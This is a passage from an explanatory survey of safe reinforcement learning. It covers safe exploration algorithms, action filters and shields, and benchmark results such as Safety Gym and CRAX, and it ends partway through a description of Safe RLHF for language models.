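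It also worked when the cautious policy came from a fixed set of 2 million recorded steps, and when the agent saw only small greyscale images. A remote-controlled race car, making 60 decisions a second, learned on the real track to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, its average reward roughly doubled and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout.

### Testing a policy in many possible worlds

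*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* handles the intractable search for the worst model more directly. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws a finite number of random models from the Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly tightened limit in every one. If at least one model is close to the real environment, the policy is safe there too.

SBSRL also treats exploration as a constraint, requiring each policy to visit situations that are uncertain enough to be informative. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already does so, the agent uses it. The designer therefore doesn't have to tune an exploration bonus, which can make an agent explore for too long or stop too early. The guarantees resemble ActSafe's in that the agent is safe in every episode and finds a nearly optimal policy after finitely many episodes. They also require at least one policy that is safe,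 with some margin, under every model that is plausible at the start.

The theorem needs a very large number of random models. The probability that a single one is close to the truth everywhere is at least

exp(−m(B²/2 + φ)),

where m is the number of state variables, B bounds how far the truth can depart from the initial model, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With six state variables, B at 2 and φ at 1, this is about one in 66 million. The agent would need about 200 million models to be 95 percent sure of having a close one. With twelve state variables, it would need more than 10¹⁶.

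This is a worst-case figure, and the researchers found that far fewer models were enough for safe policies in practice. For larger problems, they replace the random draws from a Gaussian process with a set of neural networks and require the policy to meet the limit in all of them. They report safe learning with this version in simulation and on a real robot. But the calculation that links the number of models to the probability of safety applies only to draws from a Gaussian process, so the evidence of safety for the neural networks comes from the experiments.

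## How can unsafe actions be prevented at every step?

An agent can keep its expected cost within the limit in every episode and still drive off the loading dock on its first trip. To prevent this, the agent has to test each action before taking it. One early test, which García and Fernández classified under the constrained criterion, is whether the agent could still return home after the action.

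### Being able to return

Most exploration algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can eventually undo any mistake. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that most physical systems are not ergodic. For example, a crashed helicopter cannot fly back to its pad. The paper therefore requires the exploration policy to be δ-safe. This means that if the agent were recalled at a random moment, some return policy would take it back to its starting state with at least a chosen probability δ.

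This probability includes the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings, which makes it hard to calculate. Suppose the only way back is through a door that is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. If the robot averages the two cases, it models the door as opening on half of all attempts and concludes that it will eventually get through. In fact, it has a 50 percent chance of being stuck for good.

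Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. To get a problem they can solve, they do use the average probabilities, but subtract a penalty for uncertainty at each step:

σ(s, a) = Σₛ′ E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a))]

Here P is the unknown transition probability and p is its average. The estimate is never higher than the true chance of getting home. If the door has a 90 percent chance of being open, the penalty is −0.18 per attempt and the estimated chance of getting home is 80 percent. The estimated chance of failure is then 20 percent instead of 10, so the robot will sometimes refuse a trip that meets its requirement.

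The agent then solves two problems. The first is an ordinary decision process, which gives the best policy for returning home and a lower bound on the chance of getting there from each state. The second is a constrained decision process, in which the agent maximises its reward plus an exploration bonus while keeping the discounted average of those lower bounds, less the penalties, at or above δ. The agent solves the second problem with a linear programme, and repeats both calculations after every step because it has learned something new.

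They tested this on a simulated Mars rover that could go down steep slopes but not back up them. It explored an area of two square kilometres for 15,000 steps. The table shows how much it learned, measured by the reduction in the entropy of its height map.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the other three, a looser requirement allowed much more exploration, but few space agencies would accept a 30 percent chance of stranding a rover.

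### The trouble with reversibility

Being able to return is neither necessary nor sufficient for an action to be acceptable. Nobody can undo the hospital robot's giving a patient a tablet, but delivering the tablet is the robot's task. A robot that knocks a patient over and then drives back to the pharmacy still passes the test of being able to return.

If the state included the patients' condition, the robot could never return to its exact starting state after injuring someone. This would address the second problem, but the stricter test would also forbid deliveries, because medicine changes a patient's condition too.

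Moldovan and Abbeel's framework offers a better fix, because it lets the designer add other constraints, such as a limit on the probability of leaving a set of safe states. Such a limit deals with reversible harm if the designer can list the safe states in advance. Added constraints don't help with good irreversible actions, which are much of the reason Pecka and colleagues rejected the return condition for their rescue robot.

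### Growing a set of safe states

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, an algorithm that lets an agent discover which states are safe when nobody can list them all. Each state s has a safety value r(s), and the agent must visit only states where this value is at least a threshold h. The agent doesn't know the values but can take noisy measurements of them. It knows exactly where each move leads, and it starts in a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe.

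The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. A Gaussian process turns the measurements so far into a lower bound l(s) and an upper bound u(s) on each state's safety value.
2. The algorithm certifies a state s if some state s′ that is already in the safe set satisfies l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h. Here d is the distance between the two states, and L is the smoothness constant, the fastest that safety can change with distance.
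3. It adds a certified state to the safe set only if the agent can reach it from that set in one move and can get back through certified states.
4. The agent travels by a safe path to a state where a good measurement could certify new ones, choosing the most uncertain such state, and measures there.

Suppose the hospital robot is exploring a corridor where the floor's grip must be at least 0.3, and grip changes by at most 0.1 per metre. At its starting point, it measures a grip between 0.5 and 0.7. The grip two metres away must be at least 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the robot can certify the floor up to there. At two metres, it measures between 0.45 and 0.55, which lets it certify one more whole metre. At three metres, it measures between 0.30 and 0.40. The robot can't certify any more floor using the lower bound, but it could certify another metre if the grip were near the upper bound, so it measures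 again. If the interval narrows to between 0.33 and 0.37, even the upper bound is too low to certify the next metre, and the robot stops there.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and finds essentially all the states it could safely reach. The proof needs very wide intervals. They extend √β standard deviations either side of the estimate, where

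β = 2B + 300γₜ log³(t/δ).

In this formula, B limits how irregular the safety values can be, γₜ measures how much t measurements can reveal, and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With δ at 5 percent and 525 measurements, √β is at least 488 if γₜ is 1 or more. Turchetta and colleagues used a β of 2 in their experiment, which makes √β about 1.4. They also certified states directly from the Gaussian process, without the smoothness constant. The theorem therefore does not cover the experiment. Under the Gaussian process model, a true value has about an 8 percent chance of lying below the lower bound that this β gives.

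The experiment used real Martian terrain, 120 by 70 metres, with a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored more than 80 percent of the area it could safely reach and attempted nothing unsafe. Both of its conditions were evidently necessary. Without the return requirement, the rover soon reached a state with no safe way forward. With only the return requirement, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

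### Adding reward

SafeMDP ignores reward, so it may spend a long time mapping safe states that don't help it earn reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) proposes SNO-MDP, which first expands the safe set and then maximises reward inside it. Once the set is fixed, the agent no longer has to account for uncertainty about safety.

The agent can also stop expanding the set of states it considers safe early. It keeps a pessimistic set of states that are almost certainly safe and an optimistic set of states that might be. It plans as if rewards in the pessimistic set were as low as is consistent with the data, and rewards elsewhere in the optimistic set were as high as is consistent with the data. If the best plan under these assumptions stays inside the pessimistic set, looking for more safe states cannot be worthwhile.

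In another test on Martian terrain, with made-up rewards, SNO-MDP earned 49 percent as much as an agent that knew everything from the start. Early stopping raised this to 78 percent. A variant that also weighs how likely each state is to be safe reached 81 percent, but is not guaranteed a near-optimal return. SafeMDP earned 34 percent. None of the methods took an unsafe action.

### An emergency stop

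These algorithms need a known map of where each move leads. MASE, which Wachi and colleagues built for their formulation with a varying limit at each step, doesn't need this map if the agent has an emergency stop that works in every state.

MASE predicts the cost μ of each action, with a margin of error Γ. The agent may take an action only if μ + Γ is within the current limit. If the limit is 0.3, an action with a predicted cost of 0.2 passes when the margin is 0.05 but fails when it is 0.15. When no action passes, the agent triggers the emergency stop and begins a new episode.

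The algorithm then penalises the action that led to this dead end by c/Γ, where Γ is the smallest margin among the actions available there. With c at 1, the penalty is 2 when the margin is 0.5 and 20 when it is 0.05. Penalties are therefore small early in training, when margins are wide. At that stage the agent often stops because it has too little information, and a large penalty would teach it to avoid safe places. As the margins shrink, the algorithm revises old penalties. The agent now has an ordinary reward to maximise, so the designer can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

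If the true costs of all actions lie within their margins with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent is safe throughout training with at least that probability. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that finding margins this reliable is the hard part. They prove that a Gaussian process can provide them under suitable conditions, but their larger experiments used a deep Gaussian process, a more flexible model that the proof does not cover.

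In those experiments, a simulated robot had a budget of 20 unsafe steps per episode. MASE stayed within the budget in every episode, including during training, while CPO and a Lagrangian method repeatedly exceeded it and Sauté RL sometimes did. However, each unsafe step uses at most 1 unit of the budget, so MASE's check cannot block anything until the budget is almost used up. So the test shows that MASE can cap the total, but not that it can prevent a first collision. MASE also ended with a lower return than the other methods, probably because the emergency stops cut exploration short.

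The assumption that the agent can stop safely is a strong one. A slow robot in a corridor can nearly always brake, but a drone in mid-air would fall if it switched off.

### Three ways to filter an action

A safety filter checks each action that the agent proposes and changes it if necessary. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys filters with hard guarantees, which hold during training as well as afterwards. These guarantees require a model that covers everything the real system might do, including its response to disturbances. With such a model, the filter may reject some safe actions, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

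The filter accepts an action only if every state it might lead to is safe and has an acceptable action. An agent that starts in such a state therefore always has a safe action available. A filter like this would have turned the hospital robot back while it still had enough battery to get home.

Krasowski and colleagues sort filters by how they change the action. Suppose the robot can steer up to 30 degrees either way, but only angles up to 10 degrees are currently safe, and the agent proposes 24 degrees to the right.

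- Replacement substitutes another safe action, which may be a random angle within the safe range or the choice of a trusted backup controller.
- Projection substitutes the closest safe action, 10 degrees to the right.
- Masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions. With a short list of actions, the filter deletes the unsafe ones. With a continuous range, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the whole range to fit, so 24 degrees becomes 8. This also turns a proposal of 6 degrees, which was already safe, into 2.

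### Shields, barrier functions and safety layers

The designer also has to decide how the filter will identify safe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced one of the best-known methods, the shield, in 2018. The designer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. For example, a rule might forbid the hospital robot from entering a ward after leaving an isolation room until it has been disinfected. A computer turns the rule into an automaton, a small abstract machine that records only what is needed to check the rule, in this case whether the robot is contaminated. The computer then combines the automaton with a model of the building to work out which actions could lead to a violation.

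In Alshiekh and colleagues' version of shielding, the agent ranks several actions and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the time needed to build such a shield grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method suits only small problems.

Control barrier functions are designed for continuous movement. The designer finds a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region, and requires that

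dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Suppose h is the robot's distance from the loading dock's edge in metres, the robot controls its speed directly, and α is 0.5 per second. The robot may then approach the edge at up to 1 metre per second from two metres away, but only 0.1 metres per second from 20 centimetres, so it never goes over. If the effect of each action on the movement is linear, a computer can quickly find the closest action that meets the condition. Finding a suitable h is harder, especially when obstacles move.

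Gal Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, also from 2018, learns its model from recorded data. It assumes that the next value of a safety signal is roughly c + g·a, where c is the present value, a is the action and g is a sensitivity that a neural network predicts from the state. Suppose c is 0.4, g is 0.5 and the signal must not exceed 0.7. A proposed speed of 1 would raise the signal to 0.9, so the layer cuts the speed to 0.6. The calculation takes almost no time, but its reliability depends on the learned sensitivity, so Krasowski and colleagues list the method among those with probabilistic rather than hard guarantees.

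### Which filter lets the agent learn best?

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three kinds of filter on balancing an inverted pendulum and steadying a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. They used five learning algorithms with ten training runs each, and gave every filter the same set of safe states. All the filtered agents stayed safe throughout training, while the unfiltered ones did not.

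On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average and required intervention much less often than projection. This may be because projection keeps choosing actions at the boundary of the safe range, so the agent learns little about the interior, whereas random replacements cover the range evenly. The ranking may not hold on other tasks. In a study of energy systems that Krasowski and colleagues cite, a backup controller worked better than random replacement.

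An agent that receives the normal reward whenever the filter corrects it has little reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. When Krasowski and colleagues added a penalty for each correction in the drone experiments, agents trained with either replacement or projection earned more reward and needed fewer corrections. These agents also outperformed the average unfiltered agent.

The guarantee depends on the model, and these were small systems with known equations and limited disturbances. The definition of safety may also be narrower than it sounds. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often excuse unavoidable accidents that others cause, as when a person runs into a stationary robot.

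### Learned safeguards

When no reliable model exists, the agent can learn a safety critic, which estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to an unsafe state. The agent rejects actions whose estimated probability is too high. Like Geibel and Wysotzki's error probability, the critic has to be learned from examples of danger.

Researchers have found two ways to reduce the harm. Conservative safety critics, introduced by Homanga Bharadhwaj and colleagues in 2020, are trained to overestimate the probability of failure, which makes the agent more cautious where it has little data. Recovery RL, by Brijen Thananjeyan and colleagues, trains its critic on recorded failures before the agent starts, and trains a separate recovery policy to take over when the risk is too high. Both methods can reduce accidents considerably, but an error in the critic can still let a fatal action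 through, and Recovery RL also requires someone to collect the failures beforehand.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) identifies two further problems with Recovery RL. Its critic estimates the risk of the combined system, including the reward-seeking policy, so it may reject an action from which the backup policy could easily have recovered. The reward-seeking policy also learns as if its rejected actions had been taken, so it may keep proposing them.

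### RECREG

RECREG lets the agent take an action if the probability of ever breaking the safety rule is below a small allowance for that step, assuming the backup policy takes over immediately after the action. The allowances add up to at most the total risk the designer accepts. With a total of 5 percent over 100 steps, for example, an even split allows 0.05 percent per step. A rejected action gets a value of zero, which teaches the agent to stop proposing it. The safety rule can depend on the past, as in Alshiekh and colleagues' shields, because RECREG adds the automaton's memory to the state.

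The algorithm has three modes, and in each the backup policy must be safe enough from the starting states.

| Mode | What the agent knows at the start | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | All transition probabilities | From the first episode |
| Model-based | No probabilities; it estimates them by counting | After enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | No probabilities; it estimates the risk directly | In the limit of unlimited learning |

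The second guarantee applies only after a very large number of visits. With 100 states, four actions, a ten-step horizon, a tolerance of 1 percent and a 5 percent chance of error, the formula requires about 900 million visits to each pair of state and action, leaving out a constant. Those pairs include the fatal ones, so the agent will have had accidents before the guarantee applies. Only the exact mode is provably safe from the beginning.

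Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG on a range of small problems, and it met the required safety level in almost all of them. The exceptions were mostly among the larger ones. They also combined it with DreamerV3, a system that uses neural networks to predict its surroundings, and applied it to the video game Seaquest, where one rule required a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. This version scored higher than the other methods they tried and rarely broke the rules, but its guarantee holds only if the learned predictions are accurate.

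### Learning only from safe behaviour

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) avoids accidents during training by never letting the learning agent choose its own actions. A separate behaviour policy collects all the data, and the designer must ensure that this policy visits only safe states. The policy can be a hand-written controller with some randomness added, or the agent can learn from recordings that contain no unsafe states. The behaviour policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must try a variety of safe actions.

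An agent that has never seen an accident may assume that untried actions are fine. Lim and colleagues therefore keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy:

π(a | s) ∝ π̃_b(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

Here Q is the learned value of the action, λ sets how strongly the agent sticks to familiar behaviour, and π̃_b is the behaviour policy with a small probability added to every action. Lim and colleagues say that this addition does not affect safety because the unmodified policy collects the data. That is true during training, but the final policy uses the modified version. Suppose a behaviour policy takes two safe actions equally often and never takes a third, and the addition gives the third a probability of 1 percent. If all three have the same learned value, the final policy takes the third action 1 percent of the time. If the agent overestimates the third action's value by 2λ, that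 rises to about 7 percent.

The method learned to cross a 16-square frozen lake with holes more often than its behaviour policy did. On a task where a cart balances a pole, it performed well in four of six settings and let the pole tilt less than other methods with similar scores. In the other two, it had a poor estimate of the behaviour policy and became so cautious that it performed badly.

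## How well do constrained methods do in benchmark tests?

Before 2019, researchers tested constrained methods on different tasks and scored them in different ways, so it was hard to tell which worked best. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to give everyone the same test.

### The design of Safety Gym

Safety Gym is a set of simulated environments in which a robot must reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals in a cluttered space. The simplest robot, Point, has one control for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards. Car has two driven wheels that it must coordinate, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each.

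The clutter includes hazards (circles on the floor that the robot should not enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. In the button tasks, pressing the wrong button is also unsafe. The cost is 1 at any step when the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise.

Each of the nine combinations of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, so researchers can use it to check whether a method can learn the task at all. Level 1 has some unsafe elements and level 2 has many, and these two levels make up the 18 benchmark environments. The layout changes at random before every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one safe route.

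Ray and colleagues score a method on the final policy's average return and cost, and on the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. They rank any agent that breaks the constraint below any agent that satisfies it. When two agents both satisfy it, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and does no worse on the other measure.

In the benchmark's tests, every episode lasted 1,000 steps and the cost limit was 25 per episode, so a training run that met the limit on average had a cost rate (average cost per step over the whole run) of at most 0.025. The cost rate includes costs below the limit because an unsafe step usually carries the same risk whether or not the agent has reached the limit. The benchmark paper acknowledges that the cost rate cannot distinguish steady costs from widely varying ones, and that a long run can hide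 high costs early in training.

### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms, with three training runs per environment. Two were PPO and TRPO, standard algorithms that ignore the cost. The other three were CPO and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO.

These results are averages over the 18 environments, given as percentages of PPO's return and constraint violation. TRPO had 109 percent of the return and 113 percent of the violation. The Lagrangian version of PPO had only 2.6 percent of the violation but also only 24 percent of the return, and the Lagrangian version of TRPO had 1.8 percent of the violation and 33 percent of the return. CPO had 78 percent of the return but 59 percent of the violation, and it failed to fully satisfy the constraint in nearly all the environments.

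The Lagrangian methods therefore won, but at level 2 they earned only 13 and 15 percent of PPO's return. With Doggo they earned 0 and 5 percent, although PPO could make the same robot walk when it ignored the cost. A robot that hardly gets anywhere will hit few obstacles, so low violations with Doggo are weak evidence that these methods had learned to avoid them.

Ray and colleagues at OpenAI found the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better" than CPO. The result was surprising because Achiam and colleagues had found the opposite in 2017. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's worse performance to its approximation errors and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones.

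Another likely reason is that Ray and colleagues left out the learned failure predictor that gave Achiam and colleagues' version of CPO its safety margin. They also tuned each type of algorithm by hand and warn that their results do not show the best each type could do. The 2019 results are therefore good evidence against plain CPO, but not against the version with the safety margin.

### Later benchmarks

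Safety-Gymnasium, which Jiaming Ji and colleagues released in 2023, maintains and extends Safety Gym. It adds tasks in which simulated robots have a speed limit and incur a cost of 1 for every step above it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) report in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that the cost at each step in Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks is the sum over the different kinds of violation. In the 2019 tests, the cost at each step was never more than 1. A cost of 25 can therefore mean different things in the two benchmarks, even when the tasks have the same name.

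OmniSafe, from the same group, is a library of ready-made algorithms. *CSPO* and *ProSh* (2025) used it to run the methods they compared. A shared library reduces the risk that one method wins because its rival was badly coded, but its default settings may not suit every task. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that several methods trained poorly in a driving simulator with OmniSafe's defaults, and that smaller policy updates made them more stable.

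Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, object that Safety Gym has no drones or robot arms and no tasks with complex interactions, such as chasing a moving target. Their benchmark adds these, and offers seven kinds of task and eight kinds of constraint. It also includes TRPO and seven algorithms that add a safety component to it. All eight use neural networks of the same size, so differences in results should come from the safety components. But some of these components were designed for other learning algorithms, and may work less well on top of TRPO.

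### Aiming for zero cost

These benchmarks usually allow some cost, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, looked for final policies with no cost. They compared five safe methods on six tasks, with five training runs each. The tasks included balancing a pole, flying a drone along a path and driving in traffic.

Only one of the 30 combinations of method and task ended with a measured cost of zero. It was the researchers' own method, Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), on the pole task. USL trains a policy with a large fixed penalty, then corrects each proposed action in up to 20 small steps until its predicted future cost is acceptable. It had the lowest final cost on five of the six tasks, with 0 to 1.5 percent of steps unsafe. On the driving task, a Lagrangian method with a separate multiplier for each state did slightly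 better.

The return that USL gave up varied a lot between tasks. On the drone task, its return was 242, against 249 for an algorithm that ignored safety, and it cut unsafe steps from 48 to 0.2 percent. On the Safety Gym task, its return was 6.4 against 13.7, and 1.5 percent of its steps were still unsafe.

A zero limit can also stop an agent from learning. In some tasks in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, agents with a limit of 0 had very few failures but learned nothing about the task, so the researchers raised the limit to 0.1.

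A newer method, JointSAC, does much better on running and balancing tasks. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) tested it on 11 such tasks with a cost limit of 0, while a simulated adversary disturbed the robot. They trained five policies per task and ran each 300 times. JointSAC's average cost rounded to zero on seven tasks and was at most 0.03 on the others. It had the highest return on six. On a one-legged hopping robot, for example, it had a return of 3,267 at a cost of 0.03, while the best of the other methods had a return of 1,374. None of the 11 tasks required a robot to find its way around obstacles, which USL did poorly at.

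### Which methods lead now?

With a nonzero limit, the leader depends on the task and on who runs the test. In *CSPO*'s tests on Safety-Gymnasium, which had a limit of 25 and five training runs per task, CSPO itself led on the four navigation tasks:

- On PointGoal it earned 23.8 at a cost of 23.7.
- On CarGoal it earned 27.1 at a cost of 24.0.
- On PointButton it earned 10.2 at a cost of 24.4.
- On CarButton it earned 0.7 at a cost of 23.4, so even the best safe policy got very little done.

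In the running-robot tasks, CSPO led on Humanoid with a score of 6,497 at a cost of 18.0, and FOCOPS led on HalfCheetah with a score of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that runs on a graphics processor. The experiments took two weeks and would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. They tested seven safe methods, but not CPO or CSPO, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The limit was again 25, with ten training runs for each of the 24 combinations of task and level. The winning method was the one with the highest return among those within the limit.

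P3O, which raises its penalty while the agent is over the limit, won 8 of the 24 cases, and FOCOPS won 6. The Lagrangian version of PPO won 2 but met the limit in 23, compared with 20 for FOCOPS and 17 for P3O. A designer who cares more about meeting the limit than about return might prefer the older Lagrangian method. Plain PPO, which ignores the cost, also won 2, which suggests that the constraint hardly mattered in those cases.

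The two studies disagree about where FOCOPS is strong. On the easiest level of CRAX, it did best on reaching and navigation tasks and worst when robots had to walk forward under a constraint. In *CSPO*'s tests, it led on a running task but finished with a cost of about 31 on both PointGoal and CarGoal. Evidence on Sauté RL is also mixed. *ProSh* reports that it was usually the only method safe during training, but in CRAX its final policy met the limit in only a quarter of cases.

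Chance may explain some of this. Tomilin and colleagues repeated the easiest level with 20 training runs per method to see how precise the scores were. The typical margin of error was about 40 percent of the average score with three runs and 22 percent with five. The 2019 results and those in *ProSh* both used three runs.

Benchmark results also depend on tuning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if one method gets a large tuning budget and another gets default settings, the comparison partly measures tuning effort. Tomilin and colleagues give an example from a task where a robot pushes a block. Tightening a setting unrelated to safety, which limits how far PPO can change its policy in an update, raised the return of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. All three then overtook FOCOPS.

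### Bad episodes behind a good average

Tetteh and Fleming measured how the cost varies between episodes. They trained policies with standard methods, ran each policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the worst ten. The table shows their results for PointGoal1, in which the Point robot moves to a series of goals among hazards. The limit on average cost was 25.

| Method | Training runs | Average return | Average cost | Average cost of worst 10% of episodes |
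|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

CPO is the only method that meets the limit, with an average cost of 19, but its worst episodes have costs more than five times the limit. Those episodes account for almost three quarters of its total cost, and its other episodes average less than 6. CPO is the safest method in the table by average cost, but its worst episodes are worse than those of three methods that exceed the limit.

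These agents trained for only a million steps, a tenth as many as Ray and colleagues used for the same robot, so longer training might have improved the averages. But stricter constraints did not solve the problem. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of constraint, including one that directly penalises the predicted worst cases. As they increased the penalties, the return fell towards zero while the average cost of the worst episodes stayed above about 130.

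The running tasks were easier. Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC, kept even the average of the worst episodes within the limit in every training run for three of four robots. They suggest this is possible when a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A running robot can earn high reward just below the speed limit, but on the harder navigation tasks, safe episodes were rare or earned almost no reward.

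### Costs that the scores leave out

A method's final score does not measure the harm done during training. In the pole-balancing task of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, only 0.1 percent of Recovery RL's steps were unsafe by the end of training. Over all of training, 16.6 percent were unsafe, not much better than the 20 percent for the algorithm that ignored safety. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) finds that safety filters can greatly reduce such violations on Safety-Gymnasium.

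Some measures of training safety leave out the start of training, when an agent knows nothing and is likely to do much of its harm. *CSPO* reports how often each method was over the limit during training, but starts counting only after the first 30 percent, which is reasonable for studying whether a method settles down.

The cost rate covers the whole of one training run, but no other runs. A Point robot that trains for 10 million steps at the permitted rate of 0.025 takes 250,000 unsafe steps. If the designer first tries 20 other settings at the same rate, the robot takes another 5 million unsafe steps, which the published score leaves out. This doesn't matter in a simulator, but with a real robot each of those runs would do damage.

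Even a perfect score allows some harm, because a robot with a limit of 25 in 1,000 steps can touch a pillar on one step in every 40 and still count as safe. Ray and colleagues left the limit out of Safety Gym's environments because they thought each system's designer should choose it. But Tetteh and Fleming, *CSPO* and *CRAX* all use 25, the number Ray and colleagues picked for their own experiments.

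## Can constraints be learned from people and applied to language models?

In the benchmarks, a programmer writes the cost function as a rule, such as a cost of 1 for every step inside a hazard. Some harms are hard to put into a rule. A nurse can tell that the hospital robot passed a patient too closely, but the acceptable distance depends on the patient, the corridor and the robot's speed. Researchers have therefore tried to infer costs from how people behave or how they compare outcomes.

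### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers constraints from an expert's behaviour. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe the usual loop. The agent first finds the best policy without any constraint. If this policy takes the agent somewhere the expert never goes, the algorithm marks that place as forbidden and the agent plans again. The loop ends when the agent behaves like the expert.

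Suppose a nurse always steers the hospital robot through the twenty-step service passage instead of the ten-step main corridor. The whole corridor might be forbidden, or only the stretch outside intensive care, or only a single doorway. Each explanation fits every trip, so no number of similar trips can show which is right. The nurse might also just like the passage, and most methods exclude explanations of that kind by assuming that the reward is known.

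A common way to choose among the remaining explanations is to forbid as little as possible. This stops the algorithm from forbidding every place the expert happened not to visit, but it misses any danger the expert had no reason to approach. If the loading dock is in the opposite direction from the ward, the nurse's trips provide no evidence about it, and the smallest constraint lets the robot drive over the edge. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints instead of choosing one. A designer could then keep the robot away from anything reasonably likely to be forbidden.

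Demonstrations also can't show whether an expert is obeying a constraint or avoiding a penalty. In an example from the 2024 survey, a short route earns 10 and a longer one earns 9, and the expert always takes the longer one. Either something on the short route is forbidden, or it carries a penalty of more than 1, say 1.5. Now suppose the longer route earns only 8 in a new building. An agent that learned the constraint still takes the longer route, while one that learned the penalty takes the short one, which scores 8.5 after the penalty. Which agent is right depends on why the expert avoided the short route.

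### Learning from comparisons

Comparing two recorded runs is usually easier than demonstrating a task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026), people pick the safer of two runs and also label each run safe or unsafe. The standard way to turn such answers into costs is the Bradley-Terry model:

Pr(A is judged safer than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(C(A) − C(B))),

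where C is the learned cost of a run. Adding the same number to every cost leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot show where the safety limit lies. The labels solve this problem, because the algorithm can require safe runs to have costs below 0 and unsafe runs to have costs above it.

The size of the costs is harder to learn. Suppose three runs have true costs of 0, 1 and 10, and the limit is 2. If a learned cost function assigns them costs of 0, 1 and 3, it ranks and labels them correctly. But if the three runs are equally common, the true average is 3.7 and the learned average is 1.3, so the agent appears to meet the limit when it doesn't.

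In principle, how often people misjudge which of two runs is safer shows how far apart the runs' costs are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people pick the safer run 73 percent of the time if the costs differ by 1, 99.3 percent if they differ by 5, and 99.995 percent if they differ by 10. Telling a difference of 5 from one of 10 therefore takes hundreds of comparisons, which makes the worst outcomes the hardest to measure. If people never make mistakes, as Li and colleagues assume, the comparisons show only which run has the lower cost.

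Their method, PbCRL, compensates by requiring the cost of unsafe runs to exceed a margin above 0. They tested it on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five training runs each. The agent's true average cost exceeded the limit on five tasks with the standard model and on none with PbCRL. On a navigation task with a limit of 20, PbCRL had a return of 23.4 and a cost of 18.5, close to the return of 23.5 and cost of 20.7 for an agent given the true costs. The standard model led to a cost of 27.0.

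The margin works because it reflects an assumption that accidents are often much worse than the comparisons suggest. In the tests, an initial margin of 1 worked well and 2 made the agent too cautious. The researchers could tell because they knew the true costs, but a designer who needs this method wouldn't know them. PbCRL adjusts the margin during training until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share that people label unsafe, but that share doesn't measure how bad the unsafe runs are.

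### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had already used comparisons to constrain a language model, a program that generates text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains such a model to write answers that people prefer. Ordinary RLHF often uses a single reward for this, so a person who compares a detailed answer about how to become a serial killer with a refusal has to weigh helpfulness against harm in one judgement. Safe RLHF separates the two:

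1. The language model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. Crowdworkers label each answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
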